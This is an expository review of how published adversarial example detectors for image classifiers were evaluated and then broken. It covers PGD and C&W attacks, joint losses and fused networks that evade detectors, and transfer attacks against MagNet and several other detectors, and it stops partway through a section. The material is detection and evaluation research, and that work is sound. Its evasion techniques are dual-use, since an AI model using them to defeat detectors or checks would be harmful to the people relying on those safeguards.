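# Recurring evaluation errors in published adversarial example detectors

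## How a detector is built, attacked and scored

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it. In the standard case, the attacker changes a picture's pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a network that labelled the picture "truck" now labels it "ship". An adversarial example detector checks each input, and the system gives the classifier's answer only for inputs the detector accepts.

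Researchers turned to detection because the more direct remedy, a classifier that labels altered images correctly, proved very hard to build. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) gave this as the reason seven papers had proposed detectors within about a year. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) noted that the field still largely regarded detection as the easier task. Many detectors passed peer review with high reported detection rates, but other researchers then broke a large number of them, often within the limits the original authors had set for the attacker.

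### Measuring the change

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them, one for each of three colours at each pixel, and the usual convention scales every number to lie between 0 and 1. Write x for the original image and x′ for the altered one. Most of the literature on detectors measures the distance between them in one of two ways:

L2 distance: ‖x′ − x‖₂ = √( (x′₁ − x₁)² + … + (x′ₙ − xₙ)² )

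L∞ distance: ‖x′ − x‖∞ = max( |x′₁ − x₁|, …, |x′ₙ − xₙ| )

L2 is straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single number. The perturbation budget, ε, is the greatest distance the attacker may move the input. A common choice is an L∞ budget of 8/255, which *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) also uses. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most 8.

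A perturbation budget means little unless its norm is stated. An attacker who changes all 3,072 input values by the full L∞ limit of 8/255 produces an L2 distance of about 1.74. Changing one greyscale pixel from black to white produces an L2 distance of only 1 but exceeds that L∞ limit about thirtyfold. Neither norm matches human perception exactly, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) acknowledged, but both are easy to compute and enforce.

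Three collections of labelled images recur in the experiments:

- MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels.
- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object, each 32 by 32 pixels.
- ImageNet holds much larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

MNIST is by far the easiest of these. In 2017, a standard network labelled 99.4% of its test digits correctly, while the best networks reached about 95% on CIFAR-10.

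### Building the detector

The classifier, f, computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns these logits, Z(x), into probabilities, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. The detector adds a second function, g, which returns a single number, g(x), that is higher for more suspicious inputs. In the notation of *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021), the system rejects x when g(x) exceeds a threshold φ.

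The defender chooses the threshold φ, which determines the detector's false positive and true positive rates. The false positive rate is the share of unaltered inputs that the detector rejects. The true positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of adversarial inputs that it rejects. If a detector rejects 50 of 1,000 clean images and 800 of 1,000 adversarial ones, its false positive rate is 5% and its true positive rate is 80%. Lowering φ raises both rates. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate over all thresholds, and the AUC is the area under this curve.

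The detector in *Learning to Verify* is a recent example of this arrangement. A second network, the verifier, receives the same image as the classifier. The score is 1 minus the probability that the verifier assigns to the classifier's chosen label, so a higher score means a more suspicious image. For each predicted class, Vashagh and Razavi-Far set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores of clean images, which should reject about one clean image in twenty. On test images from three datasets, the average false positive rate was between 5.13% and 5.55%.

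Detectors differ mainly in how they compute g(x). Most designs belong to one of three families, although recent overviews, such as those in Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, and *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), draw the boundaries slightly differently.

One way to build a detector is to generate adversarial examples against the classifier and train a second neural network to tell them from clean images. Gong and colleagues trained a separate two-way classifier on the images themselves. Metzen and colleagues attached a detection network to the classifier's intermediate layers, so it worked from internal activations instead of pixels. Grosse and colleagues instead retrained the classifier itself with one extra class for adversarial examples.

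**Statistics of inputs or hidden activations.** These detectors are based on the assumption that adversarial examples come from a different distribution than natural images. Hendrycks and Gimpel used principal component analysis, which re-expresses an image as a sum of standard patterns, and looked for unusual weight on patterns that contribute little to natural images. Feinman and colleagues used a kernel density score, which measures how densely training images of the predicted class surround the input in the network's last hidden layer. Their detector rejects inputs in sparse regions. A detector by Lee and colleagues measures how far the activations are from the typical activations of each class. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) lists it as the standard example of distributional analysis.

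**Stability of the prediction.** Some detectors disturb the image or the network and check whether the prediction changes. Feature squeezing, by Xu and colleagues, compares the predictions before and after simplifying the image, for instance by reducing the number of colour levels. A second detector by Feinman and colleagues runs the same image through the network many times with random units switched off (dropout) and uses the spread of the outputs as its score, which is zero if all the runs agree. The test in *The Odds are Odd* (2019) adds random noise to copies of the image and compares the logits before and after. For a natural image, the correct class's lead should hardly change. For an adversarial image, the designers expected the noise to undo part of the manipulation, so that the true class would gain on the false one.

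The families overlap. Li and Li, for example, computed principal components of hidden activations and trained a chain of simple classifiers on them, so their detector is both statistical and learned.

### Attacking it

Against an undefended classifier the attacker needs a wrong label within the budget. A detector adds a further requirement, so that an attack on an image x with true label y succeeds only if it finds an x′ for which all of the following hold:

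- f(x′) ≠ y, so the label is wrong;
- g(x′) ≤ φ, so the detector accepts the input;
- ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, so the change stays within the budget.

An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label, t. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) explains that attack papers usually report targeted results and defence papers usually report untargeted ones. Researchers on each side pick the setting that makes their own claim stronger, because an attack that can force a chosen wrong label can also force some wrong label.

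Most attacks use gradients. The attacker defines a loss L(f, x, t), a number that falls as the classifier moves towards the label t, and computes its gradient ∇L, which gives for every pixel value the direction in which the loss rises. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes repeated small steps the other way. For an L∞ budget and a target t, each step is

xᵢ₊₁ = Π( xᵢ − α · sign(∇L(f, xᵢ, t)) )

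The image after i steps is xᵢ, and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of the change for each pixel value, so every value moves by the same amount. If a value ends up more than ε from the original, the projection Π clips the difference to ε. An untargeted attack increases the loss for the true label y, so the minus sign becomes a plus. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is an older, weaker attack that takes a single step of size ε.

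*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard test. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, so they conjectured that other attacks based on gradients alone would not do much better. However, they tested classifiers without detectors, and a detector adds a second function with its own gradients.

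The other standard attack, by Carlini and Wagner and known as C&W, turns the problem around. PGD fixes the budget and looks for the worst label it can cause. C&W looks for the smallest change that produces the label t. In its L2 version it minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(x′)

where

ℓ(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The first term keeps the change small. In the second, Z(x′)ₜ is the logit of the target class, and the inner maximum is the largest logit among the other classes. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms, and the attack finds it by binary search. In the original MNIST experiments, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, while with c above 1 it always succeeded but made larger changes than necessary.

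The setting κ controls confidence. Suppose the target class has a logit of 7 and its strongest rival has 5, so rival minus target is −2. With κ = 0 the formula returns 0, its minimum, and the attack works only on shrinking the change. With κ = 10 it returns −2, and the attack can lower that value further until the target leads by 10. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that an example made with κ = 0 may lose its wrong label under any further slight disturbance. A stability test is therefore likely to catch such an example more easily than one made with a high κ.

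Both attacks, as they stand, ignore the detector. The usual way to include it is a joint loss:

minimise L(f, x′, t) + λ · g(x′), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The first term pushes the label towards t, the second lowers the suspicion score, and λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. PGD can then minimise the sum as a single loss, but a badly chosen λ can make the attack fail even against a weak detector. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far gave the classifier and the detector separate weights, which is equivalent.

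Carlini and Wagner used another construction to attack second-network detectors, fusing the classifier and detector into one network with an additional class, "adversarial". The logit of this class equals (Z_D(x) + 1) times the largest ordinary logit, where Z_D(x) is the detector's raw score, which is positive for inputs that it rejects. As long as the largest ordinary logit is positive, the additional class has the highest logit exactly when the detector would reject the input. If the fused network assigns an image to the target class, the classifier therefore mislabels the image and the detector accepts it. The unmodified C&W attack can search for such an image.

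### What the attacker knows

How hard an attack is depends on what the attacker knows. Carlini and Wagner, following Biggio and colleagues, distinguished three threat models.

In a **zero-knowledge** attack, also called an oblivious attack, the attacker does not know that a detector exists and targets only the classifier. This is the weakest test, and any useful detector should pass it.

A **perfect-knowledge** (white-box) attacker knows the classifier and the detector, including their parameters, and tries to defeat both together. An attack designed this way against a particular detector is called an adaptive attack.

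A **limited-knowledge** attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but doesn't have its trained parameters or the exact training data. Such an attacker can build a substitute detector and attack that instead. To test this, Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half and trained separate detectors for the attacker and the defender. They attacked the attacker's detector with full knowledge and checked whether the resulting images also evaded the defender's. They considered this test informative only when the zero-knowledge attack had failed and the perfect-knowledge attack had succeeded, because otherwise those two results already determine its outcome.

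Keeping the parameters secret does not necessarily keep an attacker out, because the attacker may be able to use a substitute model. This is also one reason to take the perfect-knowledge setting seriously.

Papers use "white-box" inconsistently, which causes confusion. *Provable Adversarial Detection* classes FGSM, PGD and C&W as white-box attacks and lists adaptive attacks as a separate category. Under that scheme, a paper can truthfully report white-box results when the attacker had full access only to the classifier and no attack took the detector into account. The important distinction is whether g appears in the attack.

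### One image through the system

Suppose a CIFAR-10 image shows a truck, and the detector rejects any image that scores above 0.30. The clean image gets the label "truck" and a score of 0.05, and the system answers correctly. An attacker then runs PGD against the classifier alone. The altered image gets the label "ship" and a score of 0.80, so the detector rejects it and the attack fails. The attacker adds g to the loss and tries again. This time the image gets the label "ship" and a score of 0.20, so the detector accepts it and the system gives a wrong answer.

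The label can be right or wrong and the detector can accept or reject, which makes four possible outcomes. Whether an outcome counts as a success for the defender depends on whether the image was clean:

| Classifier's label | Detector's decision | Clean image | Attacked image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accepts | Success | Success |
| Wrong | Accepts | Failure (ordinary error) | Failure (the attacker's goal) |
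| Correct | Rejects | Failure (false positive) | Success |
| Wrong | Rejects | Failure (false positive) | Success (true positive) |

Tramèr stated the rule formally, treating the classifier and detector as one function, F, that returns either a label or the rejection symbol ⊥. An image x with true label y counts against the defender if F(x) ≠ y, or if any x′ within distance ε of x has F(x′) ∉ {y, ⊥}. The share of such images is the robust risk with detection, and the remaining share is the robust accuracy. The condition on the clean image prevents a detector that rejects everything from getting a perfect score. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) uses the same rule.

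The definition covers every possible x′ within the budget, but an experiment covers only those its attack finds. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true figure, and a weak attack leaves that limit too high. Readers cannot tell from a high score alone whether the detector is strong or the attack is weak.

The true positive rate is a narrower measure because it covers only the detector. Bryniarski and colleagues instead reported the share of targeted attacks that both fool the classifier and evade the detector at a stated false positive rate. A figure of 94% is equally bad for the system's owner whether the classifier gave 94% of the altered images the target label and the detector caught none of those, or the classifier gave all of them the label and the detector caught 6%.

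Counting every rejection of an attacked image as a success can be misleading, because rejection can itself cause problems. A self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, for example, may be unable to determine how to proceed and may need a person to step in. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) gives this example and reports results for a method called CCAT on MNIST, with an L∞ budget (ε) of 0.4. CCAT rejected only 1.82% of clean images and reached a robust accuracy with detection of 75.50%, but for 99.30% of the test images it rejected some altered version within a distance of 0.02, a twentieth of the budget. Chen and colleagues proposed counting rejection as an error when the change is below a chosen fraction of ε and allowing it above that. The more lenient rule, which counts every rejection of an attacked image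 as a success, remains common. It favours the defender, so a detector's failure under it cannot be attributed to strict scoring.

The main re-evaluations span about eight years. Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors in 2017, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a single conference in 2018. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts both studies. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) addressed the noise test from a similarly named paper. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues studied thirteen defences, and *Beware the Black-Box* attacked recent defences without access to their internals. In 2021, Bryniarski and colleagues re-tested four detectors, and Tramèr revisited the published claims of fourteen. Carlini re-evaluated the Sabre defence in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), and *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) made breaking published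 defences a benchmark for language models.

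## Testing against an attacker who does not know about the detector

The simplest way to test a detector is to run a published attack against the classifier, collect the altered images that the classifier misclassifies, and count how many of them the detector rejects. This is called an oblivious attack. The classifier would usually misclassify many altered images within the allowed perturbation size, and the attack returns one of them without searching for one that the detector accepts, so it evades the detector only by chance.

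A high detection rate in this test means only that the detector recognises the images an existing attack program produces. An attacker who learns of the detector can search for other adversarial images that it misses. The test is informative mainly when a detector fails it, because the detector will then also fail against better-informed attackers, as Carlini and Wagner noted.

### How a weak attack raises the score

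FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by exactly ε, which leaves a dense pattern of uniform size that a network can easily learn. JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map approach, leaves a few large changes because it changes one pixel at a time, each time choosing the pixel that does most to move the classifier towards the target label. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) counted about 20 changed pixels out of 784 per MNIST digit. Carlini and Wagner pointed out that the inventors of FGSM designed it to demonstrate how linear neural networks are, not to produce high-quality attacks.

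The detectors' own designers showed how closely a detector can fit one attack. In *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, Gong, Wang and Ku (2017) trained a detector on CIFAR-10 images that FGSM had altered with ε = 0.03. It caught 99.97% of new images made at the same ε and all of those made at larger values. At ε = 0.01 it caught only 0.3%, even though a smaller ε normally makes an attacker's task harder. Changing the attack had a similar effect on the detector of Grosse and colleagues. After training on FGSM images, it caught only 9.63% of JSMA images and gave the other 90.37% an ordinary wrong label.

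### The detectors of Grosse, Gong and Metzen

These three detectors, all from early 2017, were trained on adversarial examples. Grosse's is an extra class in the classifier, and the other two are separate networks. All three groups considered an attacker who knows about the detector to some extent, but two of them tested with attacks too weak to show whether their detectors could resist one.

Grosse and colleagues used the retrained network's parameters to compute FGSM and JSMA images against it. On MNIST, the network classified 99.78% of the FGSM images (ε = 0.2) and 83.76% of the JSMA images as "adversarial". The attacker had full access to the network but used a poor method. FGSM here only pushes the image away from its true label, so a step that ends in the "adversarial" class meets the attack's goal even though the network has detected the image.

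In what they called a second-round attack, Gong and colleagues took images that already fooled the classifier and applied a gradient-sign attack again, this time against the detector. The detector still rejected every image, and they concluded that adversarial images are difficult to disguise. When they applied the same procedure to clean images, the detector rejected nearly all of those too. One likely explanation is that each further gradient-sign step adds more of the pattern that the detector had learned to reject. They also attacked the classifier and the detector one after the other and never searched for an image that would fool both.

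Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) did search for such an image in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, the paper that introduced their detector. Their "dynamic adversary" follows a weighted mix of the classifier's gradient and the detector's, with weights 1 − σ and σ, and could change each colour value by at most 1 out of 255. With σ at 0.3 or 0.4, the accuracy of their ordinary detector fell close to chance, while the classifier labelled fewer than 30% of the images correctly. They then trained a hardened detector against this attack, generating new examples throughout training, and its accuracy stayed above 70% for every σ they tried. Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017), in *SafetyNet*, confirmed that the joint system was easy to attack and attributed this to the detector's well-behaved gradients.

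Carlini and Wagner rebuilt all three detectors and confirmed the good results against weak attacks. The detectors of Grosse and Gong caught nearly 100% of FGSM and JSMA images, and Metzen's caught 99%. Carlini and Wagner then trained the detectors of Grosse and Gong on C&W images and tested them on new C&W images made without accounting for the detector. On MNIST, Grosse's detector caught 98.5%, and the network labelled half of the remainder correctly, so the attack succeeded on fewer than one image in a hundred. Gong's detector caught 98%. Both did much worse on CIFAR-10, where they needed a high false positive rate to catch even 70% of the attacks. Metzen's detector dropped to 81% against C&W, also with many false positives.

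On MNIST, a paper that tested only against an attacker unaware of the detector could truthfully have reported detecting about 98% of adversarial examples from the strongest attack then available. Detection fell when Carlini and Wagner designed attacks to evade the detectors as well.

### Turning classifier and detector into one target

Grosse's network already had an "adversarial" class, so Carlini and Wagner could attack it directly, searching for an image that it would give a wrong label other than "adversarial". For Gong's and Metzen's detectors, they used the fused network introduced earlier, G(x), whose extra class has a logit of (Z_D(x) + 1) times the largest ordinary logit.

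Suppose the largest ordinary logit is 8. If the detector's logit is 0.5, the extra class has a logit of 1.5 × 8 = 12, which is the highest, so the input is rejected. If the detector's logit is −0.5, the extra class has a logit of 0.5 × 8 = 4, so the prediction is the ordinary class with logit 8.

Other formulas would give the same decisions, but Carlini and Wagner chose one that is mostly linear in the logits. The C&W attack keeps its constant c fixed during a search, and the best c is roughly 1 divided by the size of the loss gradient. If that size changes by several orders of magnitude during the search, no single c works, because a value that is large enough at the start is far too large later, or the reverse.

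An attack that used the detector's probability would get almost no gradient from a confidently rejected image. A logit of 10 corresponds to a probability of 0.99995 that the image is adversarial, where the slope of the probability curve is about 0.000045. At the decision threshold, where the logit is 0, the slope is 0.25, more than 5,000 times as steep. The logit itself has no such flat region, so an attack that uses it gets a usable gradient from the start.

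The attacks on the Grosse and Gong detectors succeeded every time, and the attack on Metzen's detector defeated it completely. In the table below, distortion is the mean L2 distance between each original image and its adversarial version, first for the undefended classifier and then with the detector in place.

| Detector | Dataset | Oblivious C&W images caught | Result of targeting the detector | Mean L2 distortion |
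|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse | MNIST | 98.5% | 100% success | 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Gong | MNIST | 98% | 100% success | 2.05 → 2.31 |
| Metzen | CIFAR-10 | 81% | Complete evasion | 0.169 → 0.227 |

The distortion matters more here than the success rate. C&W does not limit the size of the change, and a large enough change will defeat any detector, so 100% success would mean little if it required obvious damage to the image. Evading the Grosse and Gong detectors took 10% to 13% more distortion. Evading the Metzen detector took 34% more, but the starting distortion was very small, and people still could not tell the altered images from the originals.

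Carlini and Wagner trained their copy of Metzen's detector in the same way as Gong's, so it corresponds to the ordinary version, not the one that Metzen and colleagues had hardened. Their experiment confirms the weakness that Metzen and colleagues had reported but does not show how the hardened version would have fared against the C&W attack.

Carlini and Wagner found that six of the ten detectors they studied were significantly less effective than their designers believed, even against an attacker who did not know about the detector. Against an attacker with full knowledge, all ten failed. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Feinman's dropout detector did best, and Carlini and Wagner called it the only one they had not completely broken. Evading it on CIFAR-10 took about five times the usual distortion, but the altered images still looked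 unchanged.

### AmI: an oblivious attack with retries

Some detectors failed even against attacks that did not target the detector. AmI, short for "Attacks meet Interpretability", detects adversarial examples for face-recognition networks. It identifies neurons that appear important for recognising facial attributes and builds a second copy of the network in which those neurons have more influence on the output. If the two networks disagree about an image, AmI rejects it. NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2018 as a spotlight, a distinction for the top 3% of submissions.

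Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, attacked only the original network. He picked a wrong label at random, made a high-confidence adversarial example for it, and checked whether AmI's two networks gave the same wrong answer. If they did not, he tried again. The median number of attempts was 25, and the attack eventually succeeded on every image. AmI's true positive rate was 0%, lower than its false positive rate of 9.9%.

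Those 25 attempts show that a detector can do well in an ordinary oblivious test and still offer no protection. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a median of 25 would mean a chance of about 2.7% per attempt. A test with one attempt per image would then have reported a detection rate of about 97%. That rate is a poor measure of protection against an attacker who can keep trying, so the defender also needs to know how many tries the system allows.

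Retrying requires the attacker to know slightly more than the label "oblivious" suggests. He must be able to find out whether the system accepted an image, or have a copy of the system to test it on. He does not need the detector's gradients or any understanding of how it works. Carlini chose this crude method to show how little an attacker needs, and expected an attack designed for AmI to be far more efficient.

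### MagNet: security through hidden parameters

Meng and Chen (2017) acknowledged in *MagNet* that their defense is weak against a fully informed attacker. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and reconstruct it, on clean images only. Such an autoencoder should reproduce ordinary images well and unusual ones badly, so MagNet rejects inputs with a large reconstruction error. It passes the rest through another autoencoder, the "reformer", which is meant to remove small adversarial changes before the image reaches the classifier.

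Meng and Chen tested their defence, MagNet, against attackers who always knew the classifier. When the attacker did not know MagNet's parameters, MagNet labelled more than 99% of adversarial MNIST images correctly for nine of ten attacks. When they ran the C&W attack through MagNet's reformer, every resulting image fooled MagNet. They argued that defending against such an attacker would be very difficult for any method, and instead proposed a "graybox" setting, in which the attacker knows everything about the defence except its trained parameters.

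For the graybox setting, Meng and Chen borrowed an idea from cryptography. A good cipher stays secure when everyone knows the algorithm, as long as the key is secret. They trained many autoencoders, with a penalty for resembling each other, and had MagNet pick one at random when it runs. The choice of autoencoder serves as the key. They reported 0% accuracy on C&W images against a fully informed attacker and 80% in the graybox setting.

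The analogy with ciphers assumes, as Meng and Chen stated, that an adversarial example that works against one autoencoder rarely works against another. Ciphers have this property because a wrong key is useless even if it resembles the right one. But autoencoders trained on the same images for the same task tend to behave alike, even when training penalizes resemblance.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, tested the assumption. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own, separate from the 16 that the defender would use, and searched for images that defeated all of their own at once by minimising

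‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · Σⱼ ℓ(Rⱼ(x′)) + d · Σⱼ max(Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ, 0)

Rⱼ(x′) is the image after reformer j, and ℓ is the C&W loss. Dⱼ is the score of detector j and τⱼ its threshold, so the last term is zero once all the attacker's detectors accept the image. As a safety margin, Carlini and Wagner set their detectors to reject 1% of clean images, while the defender's rejected only 0.1%, so an image that passed the attacker's stricter detectors was likely to pass the defender's too.

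They then submitted the images to the defender's MagNet, whose parameters they had not used. The attack succeeded on 99% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images. The mean L2 distortion rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. The attacker had stayed within the graybox rules that Meng and Chen had accepted, so this result refutes the claim they made.

*On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) recounts that MagNet did well against the C&W attack when the attacker did not know about the detector, but was less effective against EAD in the same setting. EAD limits the total size of the pixel changes (the L1 distance).

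### Do real attackers have this knowledge?

Researchers who prefer a weaker threat model make a serious argument that the perfect-knowledge test assumes an attacker who rarely exists. A company that runs a detector does not publish its parameters, and outsiders may never see its output. Metzen and colleagues observed that a classifier must often show its predictions to users, while the detector's predictions usually stay inside the system.

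Evidence from industry supports part of this. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, including researchers from Meta and Norton, argued from extensive real-world evidence that attackers get past machine-learning systems with simple tactics. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that the group could not identify a single real attacker who computed gradients.

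The case for this kind of test is strongest where attackers cannot freely change the input. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes that case for network intrusion detection, where software classifies traffic as harmless or malicious. Outsiders cannot normally query such a system, and an attacker cannot alter traffic features one by one like pixels because the features depend on each other. Published attack success rates may be too high even for image classifiers that anyone can query. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* cites studies that report over 95% success with fewer than 1,000 queries, and argues that such attacks do much worse against commercial cloud services.

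Hiding the detector's parameters, however, gave little protection in the limited-knowledge experiments. When Carlini and Wagner ran their split-data test on Grosse's detector with MNIST, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. The same procedure on networks without the detector also gave 98%. Results for Gong's detector were identical. For Metzen's, 84% of low-confidence examples transferred from one detector to the other, and 98% of high-confidence ones, at the cost of 28% more distortion. (Carlini and Wagner give the dataset for this test as MNIST, although Metzen's detector was built for CIFAR-10.)

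In the test of Grosse's detector, transferred images needed a mean L2 distortion of 5.1 without the detector and 5.3 with it, while an attacker who had the parameters needed about 2. Carlini and Wagner judged that people begin to notice changes to MNIST digits at about 3.8. Keeping the parameters secret therefore made the attack more conspicuous, but the defender could have had nearly all of this benefit without the detector, which increased the distortion by only 4%.

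Grosse and colleagues had run a similar test and come to the opposite conclusion. They gave the attacker a substitute network trained on the defender's data, but made the images with FGSM and JSMA. On MNIST, the defended network misclassified at most about 6.7% of these images without flagging them as adversarial. This attacker knew at least as much as the one in the later test, so the gap between 6.7% and 98% comes largely from the strength of the attack. For papers that claim security only against limited-knowledge attackers, Carlini and Wagner recommended making the images on a copy of the defence itself, because images made on an unprotected network understate what such an attacker can do.

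These experiments still assume that the attacker knows which kind of detector is in place and has similar training data. In the tests of Metzen's detector and MagNet, the attacker also had the classifier. The experiments do not cover an outsider who has none of this knowledge or access.

Gradients may not be essential to an attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues that an attacker could try random changes, keep the best one and repeat. The gradient mainly helps the attacker choose which changes to try. This argument assumes that random search otherwise works in the same way as a gradient-based attack, which is plausible, but the search may take many tries for large inputs.

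Oblivious tests that use FGSM, PGD or C&W are hard to defend as realistic. These attacks compute gradients, so the tests assume an attacker who has the classifier or a good substitute, and the skill to exploit it, but who never finds out about the detector or reacts to a rejection. If real attackers use simpler methods, a high detection rate on PGD images is not evidence that the detector would stop them. A defender who claims protection against simple tactics should test those tactics. If the claim covers gradient attacks, the test should let the attacker target the detector too.

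### Detectors of 2025 and 2026

The main results for many new detectors still come from oblivious attacks. *NCCR* (2025) reports AUC values for FGSM, PGD and JSMA, two of which Grosse and colleagues had used eight years earlier. When its detector is trained and tested on PGD, the values are between 0.99 and 1. *FeatureLens* (2025) also starts by training and testing on the same attack, and reports 98.1% accuracy on PGD for one version of its detector. *AEGIS* (2026) reports its highest AUC, 96.1%, on FGSM and its next highest, 94.2%, on PGD.

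Newer detectors use large pretrained models, but the attacks used to test them have changed less. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a separate detector for each of five attacks and reports AUCs between 94.65% and 98.97% on PGD. It also tests the PGD-trained detectors on the other four attacks, which is a better check than testing on the attack used for training. Their AUC on AutoAttack is between 92.20% and 99.81%. But two of the four attacks in AutoAttack, a standard bundle, are versions of PGD, and AutoAttack in its usual form attacks only the classifier.

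*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) explains that its detector works because CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, is sensitive to added noise. The detector does well on FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, whose changes resemble noise, and worse on C&W and DeepFool, whose changes follow the edges of objects in the picture. It therefore depends on the kind of change that particular attack programs make. An attacker who knew this could try to keep the changes close to object edges, and the scores on noise-like attacks don't show how well that would work.

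Researchers still use MagNet as a point of comparison. In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, from October 2026, the new detector classifies 97.8% of inputs correctly in the PGD test, against 81.0% for MagNet and 91.3% for the detector by Lee and colleagues. This comparison can show which detector best recognises standard PGD images, but not which would be hardest to evade, since a detector can rank first because it fits the standard attack most closely. Some recent authors also attack the detector, as Vashagh and Razavi-Far did in *GraphRectify*. When a paper includes such an experiment, its security claim depends on the result, however high the detector scores against an attacker who does not know about it.

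## Mistaking a trait of one attack or dataset for a trait of all adversarial examples

Many designers also explained why their detectors worked, usually by naming a property that adversarial examples have and clean images lack. They found a statistic that was low for clean images and high for images from PGD, C&W or a similar attack, sometimes on a single dataset, and concluded that it would separate clean images from adversarial examples in general. This conclusion does not follow, because an image is adversarial if a small change makes the network misclassify it, whatever the value of the statistic. The measured difference may be specific to the attack, dataset or network tested.

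The mistake makes a detector seem safe even against informed attackers, because nobody could evade a test for a property that every adversarial example must have. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran argued in *Are Odds Really Odd?* that a property offers little protection if the classifier can classify well without it. An attacker can then search for images that the classifier mislabels but that resemble clean images on that property.

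### Empty borders in MNIST

The patterns that principal component analysis (PCA) finds, called components, are perpendicular, and PCA orders them by how much the training images vary along each one. Every image has one coefficient per component. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, divided each coefficient by its standard deviation in the training data, a step called whitening. Their suspicion score was the variance of the last coefficients in the list:

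g(x) = Var( entries m to n of Σ^(−1/2) Uᵀ x )

The columns of U are the components, Σ holds their variances, and n is the number of coefficients. The value of m was 700 out of 784 for MNIST and 2,500 out of 3,072 for CIFAR-10.

The score separated FGSM images from clean ones perfectly on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. On MNIST, every FGSM image scored more than 10 billion standard deviations from the clean average. Against an attack with many small steps, the AUC was 100% on MNIST but 92.8% on CIFAR-10 and 92.4% on Tiny-ImageNet.

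Carlini and Wagner reproduced the MNIST result and traced it to how the dataset was made. Its creators centred smaller digits on a 28 by 28 grid, so the pixels near the border are almost always exactly zero. The last principal components consist mostly of these border pixels, and the last 74 together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training images. Standard attacks put small positive values on the border. Whitening then divides the resulting coefficients by standard deviations that are practically zero, which probably explains the figure of 10 billion.

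On CIFAR-10, where objects and backgrounds fill the frame, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean images and C&W images. This contradicts Hendrycks and Gimpel's AUC of 92.8%, but the experiments differed. Hendrycks and Gimpel used a cruder attack that moved in steps of 1/255, and kept only images that the classifier assigned to the target label with more than 50% probability. Carlini and Wagner searched for the nearest adversarial example and compared the average size of the coefficients. The CIFAR-10 result was therefore probably due to the attack, while the MNIST result was due to the dataset.

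Hendrycks and Gimpel tried to evade their own detector. They added penalties to the attack's loss that grew without limit as the detector's score approached one standard deviation above or below the clean average. The attack then found no adversarial MNIST digits and failed for 92% of the CIFAR-10 images. They concluded that a typical score was hard to achieve, but warned that future attacks might bypass the detector completely.

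An attacker who knows about the border can leave it unchanged. Carlini and Wagner used a more general method and changed images only along the first k components. Because the components are perpendicular, this leaves the later coefficients unchanged. If the score uses only those coefficients, then g(x′) = g(x), and the detector rejects the altered image only if it also rejects the original. In their experiments, the detector did not catch these images.

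### Removing the low-variance components

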